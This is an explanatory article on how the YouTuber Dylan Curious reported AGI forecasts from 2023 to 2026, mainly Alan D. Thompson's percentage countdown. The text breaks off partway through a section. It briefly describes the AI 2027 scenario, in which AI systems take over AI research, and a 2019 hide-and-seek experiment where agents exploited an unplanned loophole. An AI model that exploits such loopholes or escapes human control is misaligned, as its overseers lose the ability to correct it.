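# Dylan Curious on when AGI will arrive, 2023 to 2026

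## Who Dylan Curious is and the AGI countdown he reports

Dylan Curious is the online name of Dylan Jorgensen, a YouTuber and podcaster who reports news about artificial intelligence (AI). He often tells his audience how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do what a typical human can across nearly all tasks. Many of the numbers he gives come from other people, especially the Australian analyst Alan D. Thompson, whose *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026) is a web page with a single percentage at the top. Thompson raises the percentage when he judges that AI has passed a milestone. When Dylan Curious reports that the world is 94% of the way to AGI, he is passing on Thompson's opinion, and he may be more or less confident himself.

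### Channels and formats

Dylan Curious introduces himself as "an AI enthusiast and self-proclaimed professional futurist" in *Dylan Jorgensen*, his first-person speaker biography for CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. He describes his job as "jargon-busting" and mentions no research post. His half-hour session at the show covered AI tools for editing video, making graphics and speeding up a creator's workflow.

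Dylan Curious's main outlet is his YouTube channel, @dylan_curious. He turned to AI news in about March 2024, judging by the events mentioned in his newsletter about the change, *Will AI News Save My YouTube Channel?* OpenAI had just added three directors to its board, and Anthropic's Claude 3 models were new. In the newsletter, he presents the format as an experiment and credits two other YouTubers with inspiring it.

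A news episode covers about ten short items, and AGI is a recurring theme among many others. The same shows go out as a solo podcast, *Dylan Curious*, with the tagline "Just a guy trying to understand AI one podcast at a time". Five episodes from January and early February 2026 run between 22 and 31 minutes each. One of them covers an online community of AI agents, four-legged robots, middle-class birth rates, psychiatric drugs, gut bacteria and the physics of time, with a little over two minutes on superintelligence.

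MyPodcastData's *Dylan Curious* lists 143 episodes of the podcast, about one every three days. It ranks the podcast number 30 in Apple's Canadian technology-news chart on 15 June 2026 and number 37 in the German one on 7 June, but these rankings don't show how many people listen. In *The AI Tipping Point*, a newsletter from about February 2025, Dylan Curious described using ChatGPT to plan how to reach his goal of 100,000 YouTube subscribers.

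He also hosts an interview show, *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious* (2025), with Wes Roth, another AI YouTuber. It had 39 episodes by 8 May 2026, according to Podstatus' *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious* (2026). The newsletter archive *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast* has posts from June and July 2025 on conversations with Mike Israetel about superintelligence, David Shapiro about an economy after human labour, and the YouTuber Dr. Know-it-all about Tesla's robotaxis. One post there is tagged "150 Interviews to AGI", a slogan that gives no date. The show is a second source of other people's forecasts, and the hosts' questions can make it hard to tell what either of them believes.

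### What the sources can prove

Transcripts of the videos are the best evidence because they record what he said. But he summarises articles, plays clips and, on the interview show, talks with guests, so a statement about AGI in a transcript may be his own conclusion or someone else's claim.

The newsletter is a step further removed from his speech. *How Safe is Your News from AI Manipulation?* begins its summary with "In this video", so it is a written digest of an episode. Odd spellings suggest that the newsletter text was based on a machine transcript. The post on his move to AI news has "Matt Wolf and Matt Provid", probably for the YouTubers Matt Wolfe and MattVidPro, and "Fiji Simo" for the OpenAI director Fidji Simo.

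The same process can introduce factual errors. *The 6% Gap to AGI*, the newsletter that reports Thompson's 94%, describes him as a former OpenAI safety researcher. Thompson's own page lists a degree in computer science with psychology, a decade of work on human intelligence, and two terms as chairman of Mensa's gifted-families committee, but no job at OpenAI. The newsletter seems to have confused him with the researcher in a podcast episode of 10 April 2025, which MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dylan Curious* lists as "Ex-OpenAI Researcher Predicts AGI by 2027". The episode and the newsletter share several stories, including quantum biology and skin patches for virtual touch. Anyone relying only on the newsletter would credit Thompson with a 2027 forecast that his countdown does not contain.

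Episode notes are even weaker evidence of his opinion. Many are in the third person and call a solo show a "conversation", so somebody else, or a program, may have written them from the recording. Chapter titles can echo the headlines of articles he discusses. An episode of the solo podcast from early February 2026 has a chapter called "The Fallacy of Thinking Superintelligence Is Just Around the Corner", and its source list includes a post with a similar title from the forum LessWrong. It is unclear from the notes whether he agreed with the post. An episode description on the *Dylan Curious* page of Rephonic, a podcast directory, phrases the countdown's rise to 97% as a question.

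There is a similar gap in the notes for his appearance on the debate show Doom Debates on 2 October 2025. The notes in Liron Shapira's *Wes & Dylan Join Doom Debates* (2025) list a question about P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at five minutes and 38 seconds, but omit both hosts' answers. Dates in podcast catalogues can also be unreliable. MyPodcastData lists one episode, with the same title and running time, under both 10 June and 25 July 2025.

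### How Thompson builds the countdown

Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that performs at the level of an expert human in practically any field. Both require broad ability, so a machine that outdid every mathematician but could not tidy a kitchen would count as neither.

He also gives a longer definition on the same page, which requires a machine to understand the world as well as, or better than, "any human, in practically every field". Read literally, this is closer to superintelligence. The countdown follows the median standard, which Thompson defended in October 2025 against a rival definition that required matching a highly proficient, well-educated person.

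He illustrates the median human with a 30-year-old woman in India who might be a product manager or work in agriculture or medicine. She speaks two languages, will read 700 books in her lifetime, holds about seven items in working memory, and has an IQ of around 100. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she cannot build a house. Thompson lists these abilities in a table, adds the senses and an awareness of where one's limbs are, and marks which of them AI systems had achieved in each year. GPT-4 has a tick for every cognitive item except truthfulness. Most of the remaining items are physical or sensory.

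His countdown therefore depends heavily on his requirement of a body (embodiment). One reader objected that Stephen Hawking lost the use of his body without losing any intelligence, so putting a language model into a robot would make it more useful but no smarter. Thompson answered that nobody can deal with a new physical situation without a body, that Hawking had two decades of full movement and sensation before his illness took hold, and that the major IQ tests for children include handling blocks and other objects. The point about Hawking's youth concerns how a person acquires intelligence, and a machine might acquire it in some other way. The other two answers are stronger, but they depend on counting physical skill as part of general intelligence, which the reader disputes. No experiment settles this, because it is a choice about what the term should cover. Someone who doesn't require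 a body could accept every entry in Thompson's log and conclude that AGI arrived years ago.

The percentage comes from a dated log. Thompson adds an entry when a new model, robot or paper catches his attention, and either gives it a percentage or marks it "INFO" if it doesn't change the count. He assigns the first 10% to foundational research by people such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann. He then puts the count at 20% for Google's Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, and at 30% for GPT-3 in 2020.

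Three landmarks give the middle of the scale some meaning:

- Around 50%, systems should be helpful, honest and harmless, with an emphasis on truthfulness.
- Around 60%, a language model should run a physical body that moves and handles objects on its own.
- Around 80%, a machine should pass a test from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak: walk into a strange house, find what it needs, and make a cup of coffee from scratch.

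The log follows these landmarks only loosely. Thompson raised the count to 50% in June 2023 for a Harvard technique that nudges a model's internal activations towards true answers. That fits the theme fairly well, but his own table has no tick for truthfulness until 2026. He had written in March 2023 that the countdown could not get to 60% without a body, and some robots running on language models appeared in the log that year. But he raised the count from 56% to 61% in December 2023 for Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 90% on MMLU, a written test of knowledge. The count passed 80% in September 2024 because of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. That same month Thompson logged a video of a humanoid robot making coffee, but as information only, and his table has no tick for coffee until 2026.

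He publishes no formula or weights for the rises. He added eight points in 2022 for DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, and six in March 2023 for GPT-4. Many later entries add one point or none. He alone decides which advances count and how much each adds. He gives his reasons in public, so readers can dispute a particular rise, but another assessor using the same news could reach a quite different total.

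In September 2026 Thompson wrote that no single platform has to do everything for the countdown to reach 100%, and that "demonstrated capability across systems is sufficient". One robot may supply the sense of touch, another the housework, and a separate model the reasoning. But he defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, so the countdown could reach 100% before any one machine meets his definition.

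### Why the percentage is not a date

The 94% figure is the share of a list that Thompson considers complete. It is not the probability of AGI or a measure of how much of the way there has been covered. The items on the list took very different lengths of time. The count rose by 24 percentage points between the end of December 2023 and December 2024, and by three between November 2025 and November 2026.

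To get a date from such a table, someone has to fit a curve to the past percentages and extend it to 100%. The date depends heavily on where the curve starts. A straight line from the Transformer in August 2017 (20%) to June 2023 (50%) rises 30 points in 70 months and reaches 100% in early 2033. A straight line from December 2022 (39%) to June 2023 rises 11 points in six months and reaches 100% around September 2025. Both lines use Thompson's numbers correctly, but their dates differ by more than seven years.

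Several of his readers tried the exercise in 2023, and Thompson still shows their results.

| Forecast made | Reader and method | Date for 100% | Countdown in that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, by giving GPT-4 the milestones and percentages | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55, by polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan, from a chart | July 2026 | 98% |
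| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, with GPT-4 again | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four dates have passed without the count reaching 100%. Xiloj's two attempts are the most instructive because the same person used the same method both times. Six months of new entries, including the jump for Gemini Ultra, moved the predicted date almost six months earlier and made the forecast worse. The polynomial curve, which Thompson introduced as the more conservative version, came closest.

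These dates come from the readers. Thompson's percentage has no deadline, so Dylan Curious is not giving a timeline, an estimate of when AGI will arrive, when he repeats it. In *The AI Tipping Point*, he, or someone writing the newsletter under his name, did interpret 90% to mean that AI was entering "the final phase" before human-level intelligence. Thompson's table does not specify how long such a phase lasts. Twenty-one months later the count stood at 99%, and Thompson was still waiting for a robot that could assemble a piece of furniture.

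## 2023: GPT-4 and the view that AGI may already have begun

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year before Dylan Curious switched his channel to AI news. In a newsletter from later in 2023, *Experts Predict AI Singularity Months Away!*, he collected seven forecasts of when AI would reach human level and ended with his own view. He believed that "we might have already touched the fringes of AGI", and that people would perhaps recognise it only once it had a body. He gave no year or probability.

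### The forecasts he passed on

Dylan Curious thanked a blogger, Casey Armstrong, for inspiring some of the text, so he may have taken some of the forecasts from Armstrong rather than from the people who made them. He gave a year for Elon Musk's forecast and a website for Thompson's, but no date or occasion for the others. The last column of the table uses Thompson's countdown where a date has passed.

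| Forecaster | Forecast in the newsletter | Dates it implies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AGI 5 to 10 years after 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | Period almost over, countdown at 99% |
| Alan D. Thompson | AGI in June 2026 | June 2026 | Countdown was at 97% that month |
| David Shapiro, YouTuber | AGI possible within 18 months | Mid-2025 at the latest | Countdown was at 94% in June 2025 |
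| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2 to 3 years | 2025 to 2026 | Period almost over |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "Just a few years" | No exact date | Open |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 10 to 20 years | 2033 to 2043 | Not yet due |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | AI passes the Turing test by 2029 | 2029 | One version passed in 2025 |

The June 2026 date that Dylan Curious gave for Thompson is the hardest to trace. Thompson's countdown has no deadline, and none of the four reader forecasts he displays falls in that month. The date may come from a reader's chart that he has since taken down. In the 24 March issue of his newsletter, The Memo (2023), Thompson quoted Bill Gates, who thought the step that would lead to a powerful AGI could be a decade or a century away. Thompson added, "no, sorry, Bill! Give it a few months". The date Dylan Curious credited to him was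 about three years later than that, and by Thompson's own measure it was a much better forecast.

Amodei's estimate matches a remark he made on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023 about a model that would seem like a well-educated person through an hour or so of conversation, which is an easier standard than AGI. Anthropic later set a far harder one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the White House, which put "powerful AI", a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. A reader who saw only "2-3 years" in the newsletter could not tell which standard Amodei had in mind.

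Hassabis and Altman both changed their estimates. In the autumn of 2024 Hassabis said AGI could arrive in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he was saying three to five. Altman's view changed more. His forecast of 10 to 20 years had been the most cautious in the newsletter, but in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In July 2026 he said the singularity had begun, and the University of Sydney (2026) published an article disputing this.

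### Kurzweil's forecast and the Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test with GPT-4.5 and published the result in March 2025. Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to name the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges named it as the human 73% of the time.

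That result came four years ahead of the date in the newsletter, but it settles only the easier part of Kurzweil's predictions. In June 2024 he emailed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had thought he was pushing his AGI date back. In the email, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil said he still expected AGI by 2029 and still defined it as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. He added that matching the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. A five-minute chat tests whether a machine can pass for a person in casual conversation, but it does not test most cognitive tasks. Thompson logged the study as information and did not raise his count for it.

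### The headline and his own view

According to the newsletter's headline, the singularity will arrive within months. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, described the singularity in 1993 as the point when machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. All the dated forecasts in the newsletter concern AGI or the Turing test, which could come well before the singularity. Only Shapiro's is given in months. Dylan Curious wondered whether AGI was "months away" right after giving Thompson's date of June 2026, which was then at least two and a half years off.

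His own view was that AI might already have reached the "fringes" of AGI. If so, AGI arrives by degrees, and a countdown to a single day makes little sense. He hedged the claim with "might" and "perhaps", and "fringes" is too vague to test. His definition of AGI was also loose. He asked readers to imagine a toy robot that invents its own dance moves, composes songs and asks its owner for an opinion of them. GPT-4 partly met that standard, because it could write a song on request but did not start conversations about its work.

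Others made similar claims with more confidence. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, wrote that AGI was "already here" and that later generations would recognise the flawed models of 2023 as its first examples. The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", reasoning that it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. As the word "amnesiac" implies, the comparison did not extend to memory, since GPT-4, unlike a teenager, did not remember last week's lesson. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, had already said in 2020 that GPT-3 was AGI.

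*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* quotes Altman as saying in October 2023 that many people ten years earlier would have accepted something like GPT-4 as AGI, but that the field now defines AGI as "the thing we don't have quite yet". If so, Dylan Curious and his critics could agree about everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### What Microsoft found in GPT-4

The best-known case for calling GPT-4 an early AGI came from Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. Sébastien Bubeck and his collaborators there tested the model while OpenAI was still developing it, as he discussed on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). They published the results on 22 March 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper.

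A model may do well on a standard exam because the questions were in its training data, so the researchers made up unusual tasks and judged the answers themselves. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, although their version of the model handled only text. It produced a crude but recognisable animal. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top, which would spread the weight. Other tasks covered mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology.

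Bubeck and his collaborators judged GPT-4 to be "strikingly close to human-level performance" across these fields. They concluded that one could reasonably see it as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Their main point was GPT-4's breadth. Earlier programs had beaten people at chess or Go, but none could also write code, discuss a legal case and explain why a character in a story was upset.

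The paper also describes GPT-4's failures. It defines intelligence using a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. GPT-4 was weak at planning, because it wrote one word after another and could not go back to revise, and at learning from experience, because it learned nothing lasting from its conversations. It also made mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as answering 88 instead of 92 for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, though it did much better on such sums when it wrote out the steps. The researchers thought a fuller AGI might need more than next-word prediction.

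The paper shows that GPT-4 could do a wide range of tasks at least once. It is weaker evidence of how reliably the model did them, because the researchers chose the prompts and assessed many of the answers informally. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version, and Microsoft stood to gain from a favourable conclusion.

Thompson raised his countdown from 42% to 48% within two days, citing the paper and the model's release. He acknowledged a "marketing" angle but called the paper "incredible reading". He also reported that its original title had been *First Contact With an AGI System* and accused Microsoft of censoring it. A discarded title is weak evidence about GPT-4, since authors often tone down a draft when their evidence doesn't support its boldest claim.

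The rise is oddly large, given that Thompson still required a body for the countdown to reach 60%. Earlier that month he had added only one point for PaLM-E, a Google model that planned a robot's actions from images and written instructions, yet he then added six for a model with no body. He expected a language model to be running an autonomous robot in "a few months—not a few years".

### Whether AGI needs a body

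Thompson and Dylan Curious both linked AGI to embodiment. Thompson held that a machine that cannot act in the physical world is not AGI, while Dylan Curious suggested that AGI might exist first and that people would recognise it later, when it had a body and human-like traits.

The reader who raised Stephen Hawking's case against Thompson's claim argued that GPT-4 and Gemini were already a glitchy early form of superintelligence and lacked only the ability to act on their own for longer. Besides the points about Hawking's healthy youth and children's IQ tests, Thompson asked whether Hawking could have made his discoveries about gravity without ever having fallen over, held a pen or played with ball models.

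The egg puzzle is a useful test of that reply. GPT-4 had never held an egg, yet it gave a sensible answer, presumably because it had learned from the writing of people who had. This weakens the argument from Hawking's childhood, because the physical experience behind the answer did not have to be the machine's own.

It doesn't show that words are enough, however, because describing a stack of eggs and building one are different abilities, and the second took much longer to develop. In June 2026 Thompson logged T-Rex, a system from UC Berkeley, NVIDIA and Stanford that gives robot hands a sense of touch. It succeeded 65% of the time on average across 12 delicate tasks, including moving eggs, compared with 35% for the best earlier system. A person who could explain every household job but do only two thirds of them would seem to lack something, though Thompson's reader would not say that the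 person lacked intelligence.

Leaving physical skill out of the definition does not by itself make GPT-4 an AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves it out and still scores GPT-4 at only 27%, well below Thompson's 48%, and GPT-5 at 58%. Its standard is well above Thompson's median human. So the case for "fringes" in 2023 depended at least as much on how mentally capable an AGI must be as on whether it needs a body.

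Dylan Curious's claim about recognition is easier to check, because by 2026 several prominent people had declared that AGI was here. Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term, did so in March, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, followed a day later. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks agreed in May. In August the computer scientist Paul Graham argued that anyone from 1980 would have called "current models" AGI if shown them. In the remarks that Thompson quotes, none of the four treated a robot as a requirement for AGI.

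In September, Fortune (2026) measured AI against an adult who can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laugh at the right moments in a film and master a new video game within hours. By that standard, the economist Basil Halperin said, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently asked GPT-5.6, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

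## 2024 to April 2025: reasoning models, Claude and household robots

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Dylan Curious wrote four newsletters that touch on when AGI will arrive. The events they mention date each one to within a few weeks. Every specific year and percentage in them came from someone else. His own comments grew more excited, from "notably soon" in October to "goosebumps" in April. He came closest to giving his own timeline in February, when he wrote that "the next few years" would show whether AGI serves people or escapes their control.

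### Amodei's essay

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 15,000-word essay on the good that AI could do. He thought "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but that it could also take much longer. Dylan Curious repeated the 2026 date without the caveat in *AI Is Becoming More Human Than Us* and called it "notably soon". He wrote that Amodei's perspective "carries significant weight in the field", citing Amodei's early years at OpenAI.

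Those remarks show that he took the forecast seriously, but not that he agreed with it. The date was also less new than he made it sound, since his 2023 newsletter had already included Amodei's estimate of two to three years, which pointed to 2025 or 2026.

He also changed Amodei's term from "powerful AI" to "powerful AGI". Amodei avoids the word AGI in the essay. By "powerful AI" he means something close to superintelligence, the Nobel-level standard that Anthropic later gave the White House. A machine would presumably match the median person at mental work before reaching that level, so the essay implies an even earlier date for AGI, unless AGI needs a body. Thompson also blurred the terms in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, which quotes the sentence with "powerful AI/AGI" in square brackets.

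At the end of the newsletter, Dylan Curious wrote that he believed AI was entering "a particularly transformative period", because language models, autonomous agents and systems that handle several kinds of data were coming together. He was "increasingly convinced" that developers had to weigh safety against innovation. He didn't say how long the period would last or whether it would end with AGI.

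### Claude's computer use and the 83% headline

Later that month Anthropic released a feature called computer use for its Claude models. With it, Claude receives screenshots and sends instructions to move the cursor, click and type. Thompson raised his countdown from 81% to 83%.

Dylan Curious put the number in the headline of *AGI Countdown 83%*, followed by "It Ticked Up Again!!!", but did not mention Thompson, the countdown or AGI in the text underneath. He called the feature "a significant step forward in AI-human interaction", noted that it was still experimental, and raised questions about privacy and security. He also wrote that AI development "continues to accelerate", but did not link this to a date.

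Even first-person statements in these newsletters may not be Dylan Curious's own. "During testing, we saw some amusing moments", he wrote, including one in which Claude stopped coding to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. This happened to Anthropic's staff while they were recording demonstrations, and Anthropic told the story in similar words, so the "we" probably came from its announcement. Other opinions in the newsletter could have come from there too.

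Thompson had added fewer points for earlier Claude models. He added one in March 2024 for Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and another in June for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 67.2% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. People with PhDs score about 65% on GPQA questions in their own field and 34% on the others. The larger increase for computer use makes sense if the standard is the median human, who can fill in forms but cannot answer doctoral questions in physics.

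But he applied that standard unevenly. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses its own web browser. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. Thompson recorded the release but left the count at 88%. He had already raised the count for the first public demonstration of the skill, even though AI agents were still much worse at it than ordinary users.

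The table sets the main rises of this period beside the newsletters.

| Month | Advance | Countdown | Newsletter with the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 70% to 71% | None found |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% to 75% | None found |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 76% to 81% | None found |
| October 2024 | Claude's computer use | 81% to 83% | Headline only |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 84% to 88% | None found |
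| February 2025 | Figure's Helix | 88% to 90% | Yes |
| April 2025 | 1X's NEO | 92% to 94% | Yes |

### The reasoning models, o1 and o3

Thompson raised the count by 30 points between January 2024 and April 2025. Nine of those points came from the reasoning models o1 and o3, and seven came from all the robots together. Dylan Curious's newsletters would give a reader the impression that the robots contributed more than the reasoning models.

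Earlier language models usually began their answer at once. OpenAI's o1 first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. *Learning to reason with LLMs* explains that OpenAI trained the model to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to good results. OpenAI found that o1 improved with more of this training and, once trained, with more time to work on each answer. On a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored among the top 500 students in the country.

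Thompson announced the rise from 76% to 81% in The Memo within hours of o1's release on 12 September 2024. He cited o1's exam results and a difficult prompt of his own, on which no earlier model had scored more than two out of five. He wrote that there was "nowhere left to go at the top" of standardised tests. This was premature, since in February 2025 a research agent that OpenAI had built on o3 scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. The five-point rise is also hard to reconcile with his definition of AGI, because the median human would do badly on the exams that o1 passed.

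OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024. Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but the rules are unfamiliar, so a model cannot rely on remembered answers. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024.

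François Chollet, who designed the test, described o3's results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later estimated that the first method cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560. A person would solve one for about $5.

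Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" because making models bigger had achieved so little on the test. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of steps, while a second model judged which were promising. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

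Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Thompson added four points for o3 but put little weight on ARC-AGI, which he thought failed to capture "the essential dynamics of AI performance". His entry lists results on science questions, competition mathematics and software bugs, along with 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of problems hard even for leading mathematicians.

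There is no known video or statement by Dylan Curious about the launch of either model, but he did write about the idea behind them. In the October newsletter with Amodei's forecast, he described research at Meta on models that develop an internal thought process before they respond, "much like how we humans often think before we speak". He called it an interesting shift in approach, but did not mention that ChatGPT subscribers had been able to use o1 since September.

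He also used o3, without naming it, in February 2025, when ChatGPT's deep research tool helped him plan for 100,000 subscribers. This was the same o3-based agent that was tested on Humanity's Last Exam. He compared it to "a personal growth strategist working 24/7". His evidence in that newsletter that AGI was near came from robots.

### Helix and "the next few years"

Helix is a model from the robotics company Figure that controls humanoid robots. A larger network interprets camera images and spoken requests, and a smaller one turns its output into movement. Figure showed its robots picking up objects they had never handled, using drawers and a refrigerator, and working in pairs, all without separate training for each job.

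In late February 2025 Dylan Curious reported that "the AI counter" had reached 90%, without naming Thompson, and went straight on to Helix. His newsletters had previously put the count at 83%. Of the seven points added since then, four were for o3, two for Helix and one for Genie 2, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds for training AI agents. Someone who followed the count only through his newsletters would have credited the robot with the whole rise.

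He was more enthusiastic about Helix than Thompson was. He wrote that such robots "think" and that this "turns science fiction into reality". Helix had to work out where to put unfamiliar groceries, which takes some reasoning, but the demonstration covered a narrow set of household actions. Thompson commented that DeepMind's Gato had done some of this nearly three years earlier.

Dylan Curious was a little more definite about timing at the end of the newsletter than in his remark about a "final phase". He asked whether AGI would be "the ultimate tool for human progress" or whether people were handing over control to something they did not understand, and wrote that "the next few years will answer that question". The question is about the consequences of AGI, but it could be answered in that time only if AGI, or something close to it, had arrived. This is the clearest indication in the four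 newsletters that he expected AGI soon, though it does not specify a year.

In the same newsletter, he described Protoclone, a humanoid with artificial muscles and a humanlike skeleton, and also predicted that "in a few years, you might not be able to tell the difference" between robots and people. This forecast is about how robots will look and move, and robots could become convincing in those ways long before or long after general intelligence arrives.

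Thompson also expected robots to progress quickly. Earlier that month, in a note on Meta's plans for humanoids, he predicted that the countdown would hit 100% "as soon as" AI models and humanoid bodies were combined in this way. Within weeks, Helix put a vision-and-language model in a humanoid, and Thompson added two points to the countdown. Either he did not think Helix was what he had described, or the last steps needed more than he had expected.

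### NEO and the home as a training ground

In March Thompson raised the count by one point for an AI-written scientific paper that passed peer review at a workshop, and by another for Gemini Robotics, Google's model for controlling robots. In April he raised it from 92% to 94% because NEO, a humanoid robot made by 1X, was doing chores in a home. His entry relies on a company video and a statement from Eric Jang, 1X's vice-president of AI, that NEO was "a lot more reliable now", but it gives no success rate.

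Dylan Curious said the news "gave me goosebumps". He described the robot, which he called "X1 Neo", gardening, sitting on the couch and scrubbing dishes. The 94% figure was Thompson's, but it is less clear whether the explanation of why NEO mattered was Dylan Curious's own. He wrote that a home, with its many different tasks, is "a perfect training ground for general intelligence". Jang had said much the same in the statement that Thompson quotes, calling the home "the ultimate treasure of diverse data".

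Jang said ChatGPT showed that a single model can learn many skills from varied examples, so developers need not teach a machine one task at a time. Robots have lacked such examples, and homes can supply them. But Jang wanted data from many tasks and many environments, while Dylan Curious wrote of varied tasks "in a single environment". The difference matters because a robot trained in one kitchen may fail in another, which is why Wozniak's coffee test takes place in an unfamiliar house.

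In his 2023 newsletter, Dylan Curious suggested that a body would help people recognise an AGI that might already exist. By April 2025 he was presenting a robot's experience as a way to create one. If this was his own view, he had moved closer to Thompson's position that embodiment is essential, but he may have just been repeating Jang's argument.

### The 2027 projection and the mistaken "Dr. Alan"

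The same newsletter is the only one of his reports on the countdown in this period to give a year: "And if we hit AGI by 2027, as projected?" The "if" makes the forecast conditional, but "as projected" makes it sound established. He did not say who had projected it, though the newsletter confuses "Dr. Alan" with a former OpenAI researcher, which may be a clue to the source.

The most likely source is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until 2024. On 3 April 2025, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The podcast episode about an ex-OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027 came out a week later. The newsletter's warning that AIs might build other AIs "faster than we can regulate them" also fits the scenario.

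The match is uncertain because the episode notes name nobody. They could also refer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, who argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected AI to speed up AI research. The timing makes Kokotajlo more likely. MyPodcastData also has notes for an episode of 6 June 2025 that mention "a month-by-month forecast of a possible intelligence explosion by 2027", which fits *AI 2027*. The notes for 27 April credit "Dr. Alan" with a "cautious countdown to AGI" and do not connect him with OpenAI.

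Kokotajlo's forecasting record made people take the year seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, one of his co-authors, judged that most of the predictions Kokotajlo published in 2021 for the following five years were correct. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

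Good forecasts of events up to 2025 are useful evidence, but they do not test a prediction about machines far more capable than any that then existed. In *AI 2027*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Manuel considered the scenario the best-researched of its kind and quoted its authors on their methods, which were extending past trends, running war games, consulting experts, and drawing on earlier forecasts and experience at OpenAI. Each of these involves judgement, and the authors did not all agree on the date. The subtitle of Alexander's introduction is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Dylan Curious left out that doubt when he used the phrase "as projected", much as he had dropped Amodei's caveat six months earlier.

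## Mid-2025 to 2026: superintelligence, guests' forecasts and a slower countdown

Dylan Curious wrote in *Conversations with Wes Roth*, a newsletter online by May 2025, that he had started to believe AI was "already past the point of no return". This is his strongest first-person claim about how far AI has come, and he gave no date or probability. Thompson's countdown had been rising by almost two points a month, but after April 2025 it rose by about one point every three or four months.

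### The conversations with Wes Roth

The newsletter accompanies two videos, one on each host's channel. In it, Dylan Curious traces his belief to a 2019 OpenAI experiment and to GPT-4.

In the experiment, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a virtual space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored by staying out of the seekers' sight, and seekers scored by spotting them. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then discovered they could stand on a box and ride it across the floor, which the programmers had not planned.

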